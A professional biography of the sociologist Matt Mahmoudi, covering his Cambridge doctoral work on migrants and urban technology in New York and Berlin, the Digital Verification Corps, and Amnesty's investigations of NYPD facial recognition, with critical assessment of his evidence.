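# Matt Mahmoudi: a professional biography, from doctoral research at Cambridge to Amnesty Tech

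## Studies and early human rights work at Cambridge, to 2020

Matt Mahmoudi is a sociologist of technology who studies how governments and companies use digital systems to watch and sort people, especially migrants. He has divided his career between the University of Cambridge and the human rights organisation Amnesty International. According to a notice from the Centre of Governance and Human Rights, the Cambridge research centre to which he belongs, he leads Amnesty's research and advocacy on AI-driven surveillance, including its use by New York's police and in the occupied Palestinian territory (*CGHR Practitioner Series 2026 Talk with Matt Mahmoudi*, 2026). He is best known for this work, especially his investigations of facial recognition.

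Amnesty Tech is Amnesty International's programme on technology and human rights. Mahmoudi researches smart cities, which run services through networked digital systems such as public Wi-Fi kiosks, digital identity cards and sensors.

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a string of numbers and measures how close that string is to stored ones. In a one-to-one check, a person claims an identity and the software compares their face with one stored image, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In a one-to-many search, the software compares an unknown face, perhaps from a street camera, with all the faces in a database and returns the closest matches. A bigger database gives more chances for a false match, and the person in the picture may not know about the search.

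### Degrees and the Jo Cox studentship

Mahmoudi took a BA in Politics with Business Management at Queen Mary University of London. As a student he founded Politics Made Public, a non-profit that worked through branches at eight British universities to make political news approachable. In 2014 he founded favourful, an app for exchanging favours without money. A University of Cambridge biography from his final undergraduate year mentions both. By then he was an intern on a project run by the Cambridge sociologist Ella McPherson, who encouraged him to come to Cambridge for a master's in development studies, as he recalls in *This studentship changed the course of my life and career*. He completed that degree, an MPhil, before starting a PhD in the same field in 2017.

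Mahmoudi nearly left Cambridge after a year because he could not afford to stay, he wrote in *Scholarships create a better future for all*. The Jo Cox PhD Studentship in Refugee and Migration Studies at Pembroke College allowed him to continue. It commemorates Jo Cox, a Member of Parliament and advocate for refugees who entered Pembroke in 1992 and was killed by a far-right activist on 16 June 2016. Students, staff and alumni raised money for the studentship through book sales and sponsored bicycle rides to Oxford. With a large gift from the Paul Hamlyn Foundation, the total reached £104,446, according to the University of Cambridge's *More in common*. Pembroke announced Mahmoudi as the first holder in *Jo Cox Studentship Awarded*. The university's fundraisers date the award to 2017, but his University of Cambridge profile gives 2018, which fits better with his memory of a first year without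 enough money.

Graham Denyer Willis, who had pressed Mahmoudi to apply for the doctorate, supervised it. McPherson stayed on as adviser and mentor. Mahmoudi thanks her in the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Race & Mobility in the Digital Periphery* (2020), for "giving a break to a random undergrad from Queen Mary". His research on migrants and urban technology in New York and Berlin included four months as a visiting scholar at Columbia University and three at Berlin's Hertie School of Governance. He presents it as work about communities that produced him, since he grew up in Denmark as the child of political activists who had fled Iran.

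### The Whistle

He came to Cambridge for The Whistle, a project McPherson founded to address a problem that smartphones had created for human rights organisations. Witnesses could film an abuse and post it at once, but checking the footage was slow, and an organisation that relied on false footage could lose its credibility. The University of Cambridge's *'Syrian Hero Boy'* illustrates this with a video posted on YouTube in November 2014 and watched by millions. It appeared to show a boy in Syria running through gunfire to rescue a girl, but the Norwegian film-maker Lars Klevberg had shot it on a set in Malta.

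Slow verification may also bias whose reports investigators consider. An investigator short of time will find it easier to verify a witness who is backed by an organisation and has a long online history than one with few resources and little online presence.

The Whistle would collect the necessary details when a witness uploaded a report. An app would ask who, what, why, where and when, and would prompt the witness to turn on location data or pan across the horizon to show landmarks. A dashboard would gather the reports and automatically compare them with the databases that investigators use. McPherson explained on a University of Cambridge project site that she chose the name The Whistle over The Whistleblower because the platform would focus more on a report's content than on its source. She wanted local organisations to run the tool because a single worldwide archive would have put witnesses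 at risk.

Mahmoudi rose from intern to Program Lead, his title in a 2019 biography for RightsCon, an annual conference on technology and human rights. He and Isabel Guenette Thornton, the product lead, launched the Rape Is A Crime campaign at the University of Abuja in partnership with Global Rights Nigeria. This was the project's first launch, according to The Whistle's events record. He discussed its lessons at RightsCon in Toronto, where he and his fellow panellists urged developers to attend to cases in which "one size does not fit all". In Tunis in 2019, he questioned how funders support human rights technology.

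The project changed in the same way. The university first promoted it for its speed. By the early 2020s its staff were calling it a "slow-tech" startup, according to Computer Weekly's *Refugee support group works with tech startup on reporting system*, and were developing a chatbot with the charity Humans for Rights Network. An early design had relied on text messages, which required phone credit that many refugees did not have. This problem is a small example that supports Mahmoudi's point about context.

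### The Digital Verification Corps

To handle the same large volume of footage, Amnesty set up the Digital Verification Corps in 2016, training student volunteers to check videos and photographs for its researchers. According to Amnesty International's *The Digital Verification Corps* (2019), the network then covered eight universities and had more than 100 members at any one time. The Centre of Governance and Human Rights' *Digital Verification Corps* dates the opening of the Cambridge branch to 2017 and lists McPherson as faculty lead. Mahmoudi's RightsCon biography and The Whistle's team page both list him as a co-coordinator of the branch. His university profile gives him a larger role, describing the branch as "jointly founded and led" with McPherson.

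The students practise open-source investigation, which means establishing facts about human rights abuses from publicly available photographs, videos and posts. A typical check runs roughly as follows:

1. The student runs still frames from the video through a reverse image search. If an older copy turns up, the video cannot show the event that the new post describes.
2. To find the place, the student notes features that do not move, such as a minaret, a bend in the road or the outline of a hill, and looks for the same arrangement on satellite images. The Cambridge students used Google Earth Pro.
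3. To narrow the date, the student takes the earliest known upload as the latest possible day of filming. Weather records can then rule out some of the days before it.
4. To estimate the hour, the student measures shadows. A two-metre post with a two-metre shadow on level ground puts the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, and the shadow's direction on the map gives the sun's bearing. At a known place on a known date, the two angles together point to one time of day.

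The order matters because a shadow is little use until the student knows where the camera stood and which way is north. A negative result is also useful because it keeps a false video out of Amnesty's reports. Much of the footage is disturbing, so Amnesty also trains the students to recognise vicarious trauma, the harm that can come from watching other people suffer.

Cambridge's students worked on investigations into the US-led Coalition's air strikes on Raqqa in Syria, Iran's crackdown on protesters in November 2019, and police violence against Black Lives Matter demonstrators in 2020. They also contributed to an Amnesty investigation into the misuse of tear gas around the world. The branch continued after Mahmoudi's time as coordinator and took in 25 new students in autumn 2025, according to the Centre of Governance and Human Rights' *DVC Michaelmas 2025 Update*.

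Mahmoudi received the Vice-Chancellor's Social Impact Award in 2019. In 2020 the branch won Cambridge's Technology-Enabled Learning Prize in the arts, humanities and social sciences category. Mahmoudi's profile lists this prize among his own awards, though McPherson credited the students, telling the University of Cambridge that "everything that the DVC has achieved is down to them".

### Who counts as an expert

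McPherson, Guenette Thornton and Mahmoudi (2020) asked what makes someone an expert in human rights fact-finding if even an undergraduate with a laptop can establish where a bomb fell. Their chapter, *Open Source Investigations and the Technology-Driven Knowledge Controversy in Human Rights Fact-Finding*, appeared in the Oxford University Press volume *Digital Witness*.

They start from the premise that Western institutions, staffed by professionals, have largely held the authority to decide how fact-finding should work. The use of information from ordinary witnesses and informal networks has an equally long history, but new technology has changed who takes part. Civilians now film events and volunteers analyse the footage, and both rely heavily on technologists and software. These newcomers bring their own ideas of what human rights knowledge ought to be, which conflict with established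 practice. The authors call this conflict a "knowledge controversy" and regard it as both unsettling and productive.

The dispute matters to them because they judge a method by its effect on pluralism, by which they mean the variety and volume of voices that can speak and be heard. A rule about which kinds of information count as evidence also determines which witnesses and victims can be heard by the bodies that could help them. If investigators accept only videos with intact location data, for example, they exclude a witness who did not know to switch it on, whatever she saw.

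The experience of the Digital Verification Corps supports part of this argument. Aurelie Skrobik, one of the Cambridge student leads, observed that students often think they lack the expertise to investigate, and that the training removes this barrier. But Amnesty trains the volunteers, guides their inquiries and decides what enters its reports. The number of analysts has grown much more than the number of people who set the rules. Open-source work also offers little to victims in places where nobody was filming, so it could narrow the range of voices as well as widen it.

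### Showing what a model does not know

Mahmoudi had already worked on uncertain evidence from the technical side. In 2018 he was one of fifteen contributors to a workshop paper led by the Cambridge computer scientist Alan Blackwell. *Computer Says 'Don't Know'* (Blackwell, Church, Hales and colleagues, 2018) argues that an AI system for experts should display the gaps in its knowledge so that users keep exercising their own judgment. It describes four prototypes, for aid workers, police analysts, business analysts and hospital doctors.

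ForensicMesh, the police prototype, is the closest to Mahmoudi's other work. A body-worn camera records only what is in front of it, so anyone reconstructing the scene in three dimensions has to decide whether to show a person who has left the frame in a predicted position, in a fixed one, or not at all. The team chose to display only what the camera had captured. They built a bare outline of the streets from maps and aerial laser scans, placed the original video inside it as a flat screen, and added a figure for the officer wearing the camera. The figure shows analysts that the footage comes from one person's viewpoint, and the empty space around the screen prompts them to look for other sources, including social media.

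*Visual Knowledge Negotiation*, a shorter companion paper by Blackwell, Church and colleagues including Mahmoudi, applies the same caution to labels. It borrows an example from the writer John Cheney-Lippold, whom Google's statistical profile classed as female. The label was false, though it might have helped advertisers predict what he would buy.

There is little evidence that such designs work. The team ran a controlled test with six participants of the hospital prototype, which shows doctors earlier patients who resemble the current one. Most participants rated their confidence in their judgments between 50 and 80 per cent, which the researchers considered suitably cautious, but confidence tended to rise during the session. That trend is a concern for a design meant to preserve doubt, though six people are too few to settle the matter.

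### Declarations and No Tech For Tyrants

Declarations, a human rights podcast that began at the Centre of Governance and Human Rights in 2016, was one of two student ventures that took Mahmoudi's interests outside research. Mahmoudi has written that he founded it, while his RightsCon biography calls him co-founder and co-producer. *Declarations Podcast*, the Centre's short history of the programme, lists him with a second founder whose name is left blank, so "co-founder" seems the safer description.

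Students from Cambridge, Oxford, St Andrews and Edinburgh formed No Tech For Tyrants, a more confrontational group, in 2019 to break universities' links with technology companies they held responsible for enabling state violence. *The radical student activist group taking on big tech*, a 2021 interview in Huck, names Mahmoudi and Mallika Balakrishnan as two of the founding members. When the group formed, Americans were protesting against the immigration agency ICE, and Mahmoudi told the magazine that the founders had noticed ICE's suppliers becoming involved in British government services as well. The group's main target was Palantir, a data analytics company that had built ICE's case management system.

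The group reasoned that technology companies depend on universities for recruits and respectability, which gives students some leverage. Its members took banners to recruitment fairs and went to Palantir's campus debates on privacy, where they asked how many families the company had helped to detain at the US border. At Cambridge they pressed the computer science department to cut its ties with Palantir, apparently without much success. In *The University of Cambridge should cut all ties with Palantir*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper Varsity, the group's representatives complained that their requests had met with "little to no serious consideration or response".

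Mahmoudi was by then moving into full human rights work. When he submitted his thesis in December 2020, he already had colleagues at Amnesty, including Sam Dubberley, who co-edited *Digital Witness* and had advised him during his research in Berlin. Mahmoudi wrote in the acknowledgements that he and these colleagues had spent the last stages of his doctorate trying to "push the needle on the transgressions of tech companies".

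## Doctoral research on migrants in digital cities, and the book that followed

Refugees and undocumented immigrants have long gone to big cities because they can live there unnoticed, near relatives and people from home. In his thesis, Mahmoudi asked what happens to that refuge when a city buys its public Wi-Fi, identity cards and housing portals from technology companies, and when start-ups build apps for the newcomers. He wanted to know how migrants' surroundings and identities become data and then a source of profit. Most earlier research on digital borders had looked at frontiers, refugee camps and biometric databases, but he looked at ordinary streets and phones.

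### Fieldwork in New York and Berlin

He worked as an ethnographer, spending months alongside the people he studied, taking notes and interviewing them. From August 2018 to January 2019 he worked inside CAMBA, an organisation in Brooklyn that helps refugees settle and find jobs. CAMBA asked him to find out where its clients could live in a city with very little affordable housing. He also held 30 interviews with staff at six other immigrants' rights organisations, technologists and the Mayor's Office for Immigrant Affairs.

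He spent February to June 2019 in Berlin studying refugee tech, the apps and online services that companies, charities and volunteers built for refugees, especially after 2015. He volunteered at Refugio, a shared house where refugees live above a café, and joined the Berlin chapter of Techfugees as its in-house researcher. An editor at the technology news site TechCrunch had founded Techfugees to apply the tech industry's skills to the refugee crisis. The 27 Berlin interviews covered ten refugee-tech projects as well as research and rights organisations.

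Both cities attract migrants and technology investors. New York's city hall commissioned the systems he studied, while German officials mostly left the field to private initiatives, some of which they funded.

Mahmoudi deliberately uses "refugee" and "migrant" loosely because he thinks the legal categories help states decide whose flight counts. But this usage can obscure differences in legal risk. A caseworker told him that people could not be deported while their asylum cases were pending, so a leaked address could threaten one of his subjects much more than another.

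### From racial capitalism to the digital periphery

The thesis is based on racial capitalism, the theory, associated with Cedric Robinson, that capitalism has always depended on ranking people by race. Robinson argued in 1983 that the hierarchies of feudal Europe survived under capitalism, contrary to the usual Marxist account that capitalism swept them away. Europeans had already classed other Europeans, such as the Irish and the Slavs, as inferior peoples fit for servitude, and capitalism sharpened such differences and spread them overseas. Race in this sense is a claim about who may be exploited, and it can be applied to new groups.

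Mahmoudi draws two practices from this history. Categorisation sorts people into groups with a supposedly shared nature, as British officials did when they counted the castes and tribes of India. Containment then restricts how the group can move, and it can work without fences, as when European authorities transferred migrants repeatedly so that they never settled. Digital systems can do both. Some collect information from migrants, like the iris scans that the UN refugee agency required of Afghans returning home, while others provide it, like an app that explains German bureaucracy, where whoever runs the app decides what its users learn.

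Older theories of the world economy describe a "periphery" of poor countries that supply labour and materials to a rich core. Mahmoudi's digital periphery is a position that people can occupy anywhere, including in the middle of a rich city. Companies and governments turn migrants' lives into data and use them to develop and sell technology, while the migrants themselves remain excluded. He describes three forms of it:

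- **Techno-development** is the promise that technology will lift up a needy group, which then justifies experiments in the group's name. The founder of Taqanu set out to build a digital bank for refugees who could not open ordinary accounts. The project ran out of money and never fully launched, but the founder went on to sell advice on digital identity to institutions including the UN refugee agency.
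- **Techno-space** is the way technology changes what people can safely do in a place. CAMBA kept its office doors locked to protect clients' information. Outside, on Church Avenue, stood a public Wi-Fi kiosk with cameras.
- **Techno-government** is the share in governing that companies gain by supplying the tools. In October 2017 New York launched a programme to open its streets as testbeds for new technology, and within months Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had seats on its advisory council. Microsoft also sold cloud services to the immigration agency ICE.

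The concept of the digital periphery is useful for connecting subjects that are usually studied separately, such as a refugee camp's payment system and a Brooklyn street. It is less useful for deciding what to exclude, because it covers both apps that many refugees use, which yield data, and apps that nobody uses, which still yield funding. It is hard to say in advance what kind of technology for migrants would fall outside it.

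### Information panics in New York

LinkNYC is the network of tall-screen kiosks that replaced New York's payphones. Intersection, a sister company of Google, ran the kiosks, which offered free Wi-Fi, phone calls, charging and a tablet for city services. From September 2018 the Mayor's Office for Immigrant Affairs used them to publicise help with citizenship. Each kiosk also had three cameras and a Bluetooth sensor. CAMBA's staff had welcomed their kiosk and advertised on it before they learned of concerns about its data collection.

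Mahmoudi calls the result an "information panic," in which people become so anxious about where their information might go that they avoid services meant to help them. They know that ICE is active in the city, where campaigners had recorded 343 raids between January and October 2018. They see a device that collects some kind of information but cannot find out who has access to it, so they stay away, even if ICE never receives any data.

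An organiser with the Darfur People's Association, a superintendent in the city's transit authority, said he would never use public Wi-Fi, only the connections of family and friends. Guinean and Sudanese immigrants shared news through WhatsApp groups and a radio hotline. A group for LGBT immigrants from former Soviet countries relied on "kitchen talk", a reference to the Soviet habit of discussing politics in the kitchen, the one room people believed had no microphones.

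Intersection's staff told Mahmoudi that the cameras were not allowed to use facial recognition, that the company erased footage after 60 days, and that the only identifying details it held were an unverified email address, the type of device and the phone's language. They attributed the opposition to a "very niche" activist group. They also said they had switched on cameras to catch Juan Rodriguez, a homeless man who by their count had smashed 42 screens in five days. The company had therefore used the kiosks to look for a particular person, though in a vandalism case and not an immigration one.

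The city's identity card, IDNYC, raised similar fears. New York had issued it since 2015 to residents of any immigration status, and more than 1.3 million people had enrolled by 2020, which suggests the fears were far from universal. In 2018 Pablo Villavicencio Calderon, an undocumented man delivering pizza to an army base in Brooklyn, showed his card at the gate. Security staff wanted a driving licence and ran a background check, which turned up a deportation order from 2010. They detained him, and he ended up in ICE custody.

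Mahmoudi treats this as an example of the visibility that the card creates, but the details support a more modest conclusion. The damaging record was the old deportation order, which the background check turned up, and the card failed only in that it did not satisfy the guards. The worry about data applies better to the city's later plan to add a payment chip, which would have recorded where cardholders travelled and what they bought. At least 46 organisations signed a letter opposing the plan in September 2019.

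The interviews are good evidence that people were afraid and changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence of why. A public defender in Brooklyn worried that ICE would pick up his clients at family court, and some immigrants refused benefits because they thought a claim might lead to deportation. Those fears had little to do with Wi-Fi. With more than one raid a day, many people might have hidden from the city even if it had not replaced its payphones with Wi-Fi kiosks.

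### Deportation raids and kiosks on one map

Mahmoudi tried to map the fears. He plotted public reports of ICE raids in red over the positions of the kiosks in teal, using a list of raids that the Immigrant Defense Project and the Center for Constitutional Rights had compiled. On the map, the kiosks are so dense in Manhattan that they almost cover the island. In poorer parts of Brooklyn and Queens, they form what he calls "datafied walls".

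The map shows where someone who distrusts the kiosks would have to be careful, and how near those places are to reported raids. That supports his more careful description of the map as a picture of a fraction of immigrants' fears. It cannot show that the kiosks helped ICE find anyone, and none of the cases in the thesis traces an immigration arrest to kiosk data. Kiosks replaced payphones, which probably stood on busy streets, and raids happen where immigrants live. Both are likely to be common in crowded neighbourhoods, so the dots would overlap even if Intersection never shared a record. The list of raids also includes only those that somebody reported, so an area with active campaigners may look more heavily raided than it was.

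He gives no distances and no statistical test. A simple test would compare the raided addresses with other homes in the same neighbourhoods. Finding that half of all raids took place within 200 metres of a kiosk, for example, would be worth investigating if only a tenth of homes in the area were that close, but would mean nothing if half were. The dates would matter too, since a kiosk cannot have contributed to a raid that happened before it was installed. Records of ICE's requests to Intersection would be better evidence than any map.

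The map contains no information about how anyone moved, so it does not support his claim, later in the thesis, that it showed how limited vulnerable migrants are in their physical movement.

### Refugee tech in Berlin

In Berlin, by contrast, many of the tools collected little data from refugees because few refugees seemed to use them. Mahmoudi and the research group Betterplace Lab counted at least 70 digital projects for refugees, many of them from 2015 and 2016, when new ones appeared almost weekly. About 40 were left by spring 2019.

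His main evidence on use comes from a 2019 study by Safa'a AbuJarour and colleagues, one of whom was a Syrian refugee he met at Refugio. They examined the home screens of 280 phones in Berlin, belonging to 101 refugees, 107 Germans and 72 other immigrants. The thesis reproduces the ten most common apps, and the numbers of people below are calculated from its percentages.

| App | Share of all 280 people | Number of people |
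|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 69.64% | 195 |
| Facebook Messenger | 37.86% | 106 |
| YouTube | 37.50% | 105 |
| Facebook | 31.79% | 89 |
| Instagram | 26.79% | 75 |
| Telekom.de | 20.71% | 58 |
| DB Navigator (German trains) | 16.79% | 47 |
| arabdict (Arabic dictionary) | 13.93% | 39 |
| Spotify | 13.21% | 37 |
| Snapchat | 13.21% | 37 |

None of the ten apps was built for refugees, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Mahmoudi captions it as showing the apps of refugees and newcomers, but the percentages cover the whole sample, including the Germans. An app that only refugees used would have needed 37 of the 101 refugees, more than a third, to tie for ninth place. A tool that one refugee in five kept on the home screen would have been a respectable success, but it would not appear in the table. Several of the Berlin projects were also websites, which have no home-screen icon unless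 the user adds one.

More broadly, Mahmoudi reports, the study found that mainstream apps were far more common on home screens than apps designed for refugees, and his interviews suggest the same. The refugee who had worked on the study said that people who downloaded refugee apps usually deleted them, while developers kept citing the downloads. The developers of Integreat, an app with local information for newcomers, tested its design with the municipalities that paid for it and had no definite way of knowing who used it.

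Jobs4Refugees, a job-matching service, told Mahmoudi that its Facebook page had "22,000 refugees". This was the number of people who had liked the page, and nobody could know how many were refugees. When he asked the founder why refugees chose the service, the founder answered, "to be honest, I don't know". Mahmoudi argues that such projects sell "digital refugeeness", an image of the refugee as helpless and unfamiliar with technology, which attracts money whether or not any refugee takes part. Yet the same founder said that he and a colleague had once registered about 200 refugees in two days by hanging up signs in several languages near the camps. People did want help finding work, but it remained unknown whether they wanted it from this platform.

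### What the book changed

The University of California Press published Mahmoudi's *Migrants in the Digital Periphery* in February 2025. The book takes its two cities, its three forms of the digital periphery and its main arguments from the thesis. It differs mainly in emphasis. Mahmoudi had remarked in the thesis's literature review that racism is a feature of racial capitalism and not a bug, and this became the title of the book's opening chapter. "Neo-Luddism", which he had discussed in the last few pages of a thesis chapter, is now in the title of the book's third part.

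The phrase about features and bugs comes from software, where a bug is a mistake for engineers to fix and a feature is included because it serves the people who built or bought the product. If racism in technology is a bug, better data and more diverse engineers should remove it. Mahmoudi thinks they would not, and he explains why with an example from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. Facial recognition that is bad at telling Black people apart leads the police to stop the wrong people. Correcting the error would let a force that already singles out Black people do so more efficiently.

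This is persuasive about remedies, since an accurate tool can serve an unjust purpose. The claim that technology companies' profits depend on race needs more support. The thesis cites a finding that 40 per cent of European start-ups classed as AI companies made no material use of AI, which suggests a rival explanation for Berlin. Investors evidently pay for fashionable labels even in fields that have nothing to do with refugees. Race may still explain who gets used as a label and who has too little power to object. A comparison with the apps that developers made for Ukrainians after 2022 would help separate the two explanations.

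Mahmoudi's idea of "surrogate data" is a response to Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which describes companies that record what people do online, predict what they will do next and sell the predictions. Mahmoudi objects that surveillance for profit is much older than the internet. He also argues that the business he saw did not need behavioural data because it used surrogate data, meaning guesses about a group that stand in for information from its members. The 22,000 likes are the clearest example.

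The idea explains how an app without users can stay in business, which Zuboff's theory does not. It fits New York less well, because LinkNYC carried advertising, gathered details from millions of phones and adapted its screens to each neighbourhood, which is close to the model Zuboff describes. German officials also wanted real data. From 2017 the federal migration office could search the phones of asylum seekers without passports to check where they came from. According to a German civil rights group, 64 per cent of the searches produced nothing usable, 34 per cent confirmed the applicant's account and 2 per cent contradicted it.

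Mahmoudi proposes refusal as the remedy. He follows later writers who read the Luddites, English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, as opponents of what the machines did to working people, not of machinery as such. His examples in the thesis range from avoiding the kiosks, or putting warning stickers on them, to smashing their screens. Refusal can also mean building something, as with Good Call NYC, a telephone hotline that connected people under arrest with a public defender in under 40 seconds and, by design, had no access to their data. It then struggled to raise money, which its founder attributed to its refusal to charge for the service or profit from its users in other ways.

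The migrants who avoided official services mostly moved to WhatsApp and Facebook, and Mahmoudi names Facebook among the companies that profit from refugee tech. These platforms still collected their data, but the migrants may have judged this less likely to get them deported than data collection by official services.

### Sample, advocacy and the missing diasporas

Fifty-seven interviews in two cities can show that a fear exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Many of the interviewees were caseworkers, lawyers and organisers who described other people's worries, and some were campaigning against the kiosks. The interviews largely leave out immigrants who used the free Wi-Fi without worrying, as well as those who avoided every organisation and may have been the most frightened.

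Mahmoudi calls his writing "an act of advocacy" that carries obligations to the communities in it, and he does not claim to be neutral. He defends this by arguing that research on refugees and technology had tended to praise the tools without asking their intended users, so he deliberately gave those users' views more weight. He discloses that he is the son of refugees and a Cambridge researcher whom the police treat differently from his subjects. He discussed emerging findings with local contacts. He would also have liked participants to help interpret the material, but lacked the time and money.

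This openness helps readers allow for his sympathies, though it does not fill gaps in the evidence. He says he is concerned with how people experience these systems and makes no serious claims about their inner workings. The thesis is strong on people's experience, but whether kiosk data reaches ICE depends on how the systems work. He usually hedges that claim with "may" or "potentially", yet elsewhere he writes that law enforcement agencies "have weaponised" the city's digital services for immigrants.

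Despite the language of machine-breaking, he accepts that technology brings displaced people "a great many benefits", and that an identity card open to everyone could do much to protect immigrants. One of his Berlin interviewees said that even people who could not read had learned to use Facebook and WhatsApp, because they needed them to survive and to reach their families.

In her review *Matt Mahmoudi, Migrants in the Digital Periphery* for the International Journal of Communication, Natalia Rabahi (2025) calls the book crucial for scholars of migration and technology. Her one criticism is that he "would have benefited from spending time with diasporas" to see how they use technology to get around digital cities. The British Sociological Association shortlisted the book for its Philip Abrams Memorial Prize in 2026. Some of the other warm recognition came from people with ties to Mahmoudi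 or the book. Cambridge Digital Humanities held a panel on it that included his former supervisor and Myria Georgiou, who had endorsed the book for its publisher.

Rabahi's point is fair, and it applies to the most hopeful part of Mahmoudi's argument, that migrants' own networks serve them better than refugee tech does. His best example is Syrische Frauen in Deutschland, a Facebook group in which 19,000 women answered one another's questions about life in Germany and moderators sorted the answers by topic. He did not study such groups more closely because a Syrian in Berlin who had taken part in at least twenty research projects told him that researchers treated refugees like "lab rats", and he did not want to add to that. But as a result, his evidence that the group works comes from its founder, an enthusiastic member, and a membership figure not much more informative than the 22,000 likes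 he was right to distrust.

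## Investigating facial recognition at Amnesty Tech since 2020

Mahmoudi joined Amnesty before he finished his doctorate. The exact date is unclear, but he thanked colleagues there in December 2020, and by June 2021 Amnesty was quoting him as its researcher on artificial intelligence and human rights. Haymarket Books' *Matt Mahmoudi*, an undated biography, credits him with two years of "leading the effort to ban facial recognition technologies" at Amnesty Tech. Just Security's *Matt Mahmoudi*, also undated but recent enough to list his 2025 book, adds the title of interim head of Amnesty's Silicon Valley Initiative. Amnesty called him only "Researcher & Advisor on AI and Human Rights" in November 2025, so he may have left the interim post by then. The Cambridge notice for his 2026 talk still lists him at Amnesty, and he was probably there late that year.

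Mahmoudi's share of the work is harder to establish because Amnesty usually publishes under its own name. Just Security names him as lead author of *Automated Apartheid*, the 2023 report on Israeli facial recognition. In New York he was a regular spokesman for a campaign that also relied on thousands of volunteers, outside data scientists and a team of lawyers.

### Counting New York's cameras

Amnesty launched Ban the Scan, its campaign against the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance, in January 2021, starting with New York. According to Scoop's *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing*, the campaign's website helped residents write comments on how their police used the technology. Amnesty also cited tenants led by Tranae Moran and Fabian Rogers, who had successfully fought their landlord's plan to install facial recognition in their housing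 complex. He dropped the plan in November 2019.

The New York Police Department (NYPD) had used facial recognition in 22,000 cases since 2017 but refused to give details, so Amnesty decided to count the cameras whose footage the police could search. It opened the project to volunteers on 4 May 2021. Amnesty International's *Surveillance city* describes the method. Volunteers tagged every camera they could see in Google Street View images of intersections, and three people checked each intersection. In three weeks, more than 5,500 volunteers from 144 countries gave 18,841 hours. They found 15,280 cameras: 8,220 in Brooklyn, 3,590 in Manhattan and 3,470 in the Bronx.

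Having three people check each intersection helps to correct individual mistakes, but photographs do not show whether a camera works or whether the police have ever asked for its footage. The total also mixes public and private cameras. Around Grand Street and Eldridge Street, near the site of Black Lives Matter protests, Amnesty found three police cameras, four other public ones and more than 170 private ones, so the police owned fewer than one in fifty. Mahmoudi told New Yorkers, "You are never anonymous." That is a fair warning about what the police could do with everybody's footage, but the count is not evidence that they were doing it.

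Amnesty named East New York in Brooklyn as the most surveilled neighbourhood, with 577 cameras. Its residents are 54.4 per cent Black and 8.4 per cent white. The camera count is a raw total, and a larger neighbourhood will have more cameras even if each corner has the same number.

The follow-up of February 2022 dealt with this better. By then volunteers had covered all five boroughs and found more than 25,500 cameras. *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine* explains that Amnesty International analysed them with data scientists, geographers and 3D modellers. They compared the camera data with statistics on stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping people in the street and patting them down for weapons. New Yorkers in areas with a greater risk of being stopped were also more exposed to cameras. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, the concentration of cameras rose with the proportion of non-white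 residents. Amnesty did not report that second pattern for Manhattan or Staten Island.

In *More facial recognition technology reported in non-white areas of NYC*, El-Bawab and Alfonseca (2022) quoted Mahmoudi's conclusion that the police's use of facial recognition "helps to reinforce discriminatory policing against minority communities". The study supports a narrower claim, because it measured where cameras were, not where the police ran searches, and many of the cameras belonged to shops and landlords who had their own reasons for installing them. NY City Lens' *Advocates Warn Against Racial Bias of 'Digital Stop-and-Frisk'* (2022) more cautiously describes a correlation. Still, if the police do search local footage, people who already face the most stops would also face the most searches. The question was relevant at the time because Mayor Eric Adams was proposing to expand facial recognition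 in response to rising crime.

### The police records

Amnesty needed police files to learn how officers used the software. Its interest came from a case in the summer of 2020, when officers went to the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter protester who had allegedly shouted into a policeman's ear. They could not produce a search warrant, and Amnesty thought they had probably identified him by facial recognition.

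Amnesty International USA asked the police for records on facial recognition, drones, phone-tracking devices, sound recorders and software that recognises people by their walk. When they refused, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy and civil rights group, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel sued on Amnesty's behalf. S.T.O.P. (2021) announced the suit, an Article 78 proceeding, which is the usual way to challenge a decision by a New York public body. Amnesty later called it a "five-year long lawsuit", but the five years are counted from the records request.

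| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Amnesty requests records covering 1 March to 1 September 2020 | 0 |
| July 2021 | S.T.O.P. sues after the police reject the request and an appeal | 10 |
| July 2022 | Justice Laurence Love rules for Amnesty | 22 |
| November 2025 | Amnesty and S.T.O.P. publish their findings | 62 |

The lawsuit itself had lasted about four years and four months. More than three of those years came after Amnesty had won.

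In court, the police argued that the request was too burdensome and at one point said it covered 30 million documents. The two sides then negotiated the number down to 2,700. According to Amnesty International, Love found that Amnesty had "utterly refuted" the burden argument and ordered the police to hand over the documents. Biometric Update's *NYPD to produce biometric monitoring of protesters or reply individually* describes a slightly weaker order, under which the police had to release the records or explain why they could not.

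Amnesty and S.T.O.P. presented their first findings on 13 November 2025 in a press release, Amnesty International's *USA* (2025). The most striking examples concern how little it took to start a search:

- At a New Year's Eve party in Times Square in 2019, someone reported two men who "were not dancing like everyone else", one of whom had shouted into his phone "in a Middle Eastern language". The police ran facial recognition on them.
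- The same night, the police used it on people who had posted that New Year's Eve in Times Square was "da BOMB".
- In April 2020 they used it to identify two singers because of what was in their music video.
- On 5 June 2020 they used it to identify a Black Lives Matter protester who had written "cops should die" on social media.

The report against the two men in Times Square is a much more damning example than the others, because it described only their language and manners. An officer who sees the word "bomb" next to "Times Square" on New Year's Eve has a reason to look twice, although reading the whole post should have been enough. Most forces would check a post about killing police officers, even if Amnesty is right that it was hyperbole.

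Only two of the six incidents that Amnesty dated took place during the 2020 protests it had asked about. In one of them, on 3 June, the police decided to keep monitoring a "controversial protestor on twitter" while acknowledging that they had seen no threat. The release does not give the total number of searches recorded in the 2,700 documents, so the examples show that officers could search for a face on very weak grounds, but not how often they did.

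The groups also reported that the police had spent more than $5 million on facial recognition in 2019 and 2020, and had stopped tracking its accuracy in 2015 because the error rate was too high. Officers had worked with the US Marshals Service to hire a facial recognition company to look into a private Instagram account, which broke the department's policy.

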